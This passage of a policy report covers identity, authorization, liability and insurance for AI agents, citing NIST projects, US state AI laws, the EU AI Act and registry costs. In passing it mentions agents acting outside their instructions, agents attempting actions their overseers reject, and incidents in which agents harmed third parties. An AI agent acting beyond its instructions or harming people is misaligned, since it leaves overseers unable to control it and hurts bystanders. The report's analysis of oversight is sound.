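A separate NIST project would demonstrate how to identify agents and control what they can access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with agents inside a business, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. The first phase excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, though later phases could include them. The project's main product would be a guide to using existing standards and commercial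 technology. A dental clinic could use such a guide to manage its own agent, but a supplier would still have no common way to check that agent.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reported that the proposal had attracted more than 600 formal responses, but still described the project as "planned" in November 2026. NIST can produce standards that companies widely adopt, as it did for post-quantum encryption. In that case, NIST chose particular designs and governments set deadlines for using them, but NIST has not chosen designs or set deadlines for agent IDs.

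Consumer agents are harder to deal with than business ones. NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords, so a website may be unable to tell the agent from its user. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways to log in without passwords, is in the early stages of developing credentials that tie an agent to its user. NIST warns that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. SET failed partly because it asked too much of shoppers.

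A government can also help by requiring a protection in what it buys, which guarantees suppliers a customer before anyone else wants the protection. Chan and colleagues expect government and regulated fields such as health care to want certified agents, because software in those fields often already has to meet quality standards.

The federal government's experience with IPv6, the internet's newer addressing system, suggests that buying a technology does not ensure its use. In 2005 the White House told agencies to prepare their main networks for IPv6 by mid-2008, and purchasing rules later required equipment that supported it. But many agencies kept using the old system, and in 2020 a new order gave them until 2025 to move 80% of the devices on their networks completely to IPv6. Agencies that bought AI agents with IDs might likewise never check the IDs. They also have no common ID system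 to require yet. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government lacked a unified way to establish agents' identities across agencies.

### What current rules require

The main AI laws and commitments give duties to particular companies. None requires websites and agents to share a system for identification or repair.

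| Rule | Main requirements | Does it create a shared system for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks; developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No, though a state office collects incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No; the state registers developers, not agents |
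| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large developers of such models undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Providers must build in automatic records and human oversight | No, though a public database will list many high-risk systems |
| White House accord, signed September 29, 2026 | Six companies form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 | No |

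The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York and California laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois audits. An amendment in July 2026 delayed the EU's dates, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The White House accord is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

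California's reporting system comes closest to shared infrastructure, because both developers and the public can use it. But it covers only very serious events, such as a death or injury caused by losing control of an advanced model. Neither the visit to Robb's house nor the attack on Shambaugh would qualify.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules would require something like an oversight layer, but only for certain uses, such as hiring and credit decisions. An agent that sells keyboards would normally fall outside them. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could help providers meet this duty, though an on-screen notice can also satisfy it.

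US agencies have published voluntary advice on agents that act outside their instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends preserving evidence, shutting down the unwanted activity and notifying the government. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The advice is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them.

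These measures could still make agents safer, for example if an auditor finds that a company does not monitor its agents properly. But they do not solve the coordination problem that the 1893 railway law addressed by requiring couplers to lock together automatically. A comparable law for agents might require large marketplaces to accept any agent ID that meets a common security standard.

### Liability and insurance

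The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would address the problem of benefits going to strangers, because developers would save money by preventing harm to them. As of December 4, 2026, the bill was only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

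Even if the bill passed, a victim would have to find out which model had caused the harm. This is hard when an operator switches between models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Developers would also want records that could clear them when another company's model was responsible. The law would therefore increase demand for agent IDs and logs, but somebody would still have to build them.

An example with invented numbers shows how low Zittrain's proposed cap on liability for labeled agents might have to be. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 million in harm. If victims can trace only one in ten unlabeled agents to their operators, the operator's expected liability is $1,000 a year. A label that always identified the operator would raise this to $10,000. To keep the label from increasing the operator's expected liability, the cap would have to be $1 million or less.

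At that level, victims would receive $1 million every time instead of $10 million one time in ten. The average payout would be the same, but victims would gain certainty and the agent would be easier to stop. The cap could be higher if labels had other advantages. For example, if websites gave labeled agents better access, worth $2,000 a year to the operator, a cap of $3 million would be low enough.

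American copyright law already offers a similar bargain. Since 1998 it has protected websites from damages for material their users post if, among other conditions, the sites register a contact for complaints and remove material after a valid complaint. Large platforms widely adopted the system, which made it easier for copyright owners to reach them. But sites have also removed lawful material after mistaken or dishonest complaints. A cap for labeled agents could have side effects too, such as making operators less careful about harms far above the limit. It would also give criminals little reason to label their agents.

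Zittrain thinks a cap could work especially well if most agents come from a few large consumer platforms, since each platform could label millions of them. The idea is still far from becoming law. In March 2026, participants in a Harvard workshop that Zittrain helped organize were asking whether agents should have "license plates" at all and how anonymous the plates should be, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026).

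Insurers could turn the threat of liability into practical safety requirements. Fire insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s to test electrical products, and its mark became a common requirement. An insurer that tests agents would have a better incentive than TRUSTe did, because it loses money when it approves an unsafe agent. In 2025 a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. No public evidence yet shows whether insured agents cause less harm.

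Insurers also have little experience to base prices on. Chan and colleagues suggest using records from oversight layers that show which agents most often attempt actions their overseers reject. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk, and in 2025 several large ones asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Insurance also does little for third parties unless they can make a successful claim against the policyholder.

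### Closed systems and neutral ones

A large company might build the infrastructure and use it to keep competitors out, for instance by refusing to recognize their IDs. Chan and colleagues also worry that businesses that depend on advertising could design protocols that make it hard for agents to block ads.

It can be hard to separate safety from self-interest. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon complained that Comet's agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying a competitor so that shoppers would keep seeing Amazon's advertisements. Both complaints could be fair. A marketplace has good reasons to want agents to identify themselves, but one with its own shopping assistant, like Amazon, can also use that information to exclude them.

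Interoperability rules limit this power by making large companies connect with competitors. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Meta to let other messaging services that request it exchange messages with WhatsApp. Meta began offering this in Europe in November 2025, first with two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. The rule has not yet done much to weaken WhatsApp's network effect.

Applying such a rule to agents would require a minimum level of security. If marketplaces had to accept IDs from every registry, criminals would use the most careless one. A better rule would let a marketplace reject a registry's IDs if the registry failed a published test, but not simply because a competitor ran it.

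Neutral governance means that no single competitor controls the shared system. MCP and A2A already belong to a nonprofit foundation, and Hadfield and colleagues want independent registries for agent IDs. A neutrally governed system can still leave one company running part of it without competition. ICANN, a nonprofit, coordinates the internet's domain names, but one company, Verisign, runs the registry for every address ending in .com. Between 2021 and 2024, Verisign raised its annual wholesale price from $7.85 to $10.26. The owner of an established .com address can't switch to another registry without changing the address. Agent operators would need to be able to move an agent's ID from one registry to another to avoid this problem.

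### What it might cost

Let's Encrypt shows that a shared system can be cheap to run once it is automatic. In 2020, it reported serving almost 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and about $3.35 million a year, or less than two cents per website. Sponsors and donors pay for it. But Let's Encrypt checks only that someone controls a web address. A registry that verified legal identities, canceled stolen IDs and responded to court orders would need more staff per customer.

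Small fees could pay for such a registry. ICANN charges companies that sell domain names about 20 cents per name each year. The same fee on 100 million agents would raise $20 million a year. However, a registry would probably have to charge operators instead of individual agents, since some agents exist for less than a second.

No one seems to have published an estimate of what it would cost to build and run agent IDs, certification or rollbacks across the internet. NIST's concept paper and the page for its standards initiative give no budget or staff numbers. ARIA names five people on the Scaling Trust team, not counting the researchers and engineers whose projects it funds.
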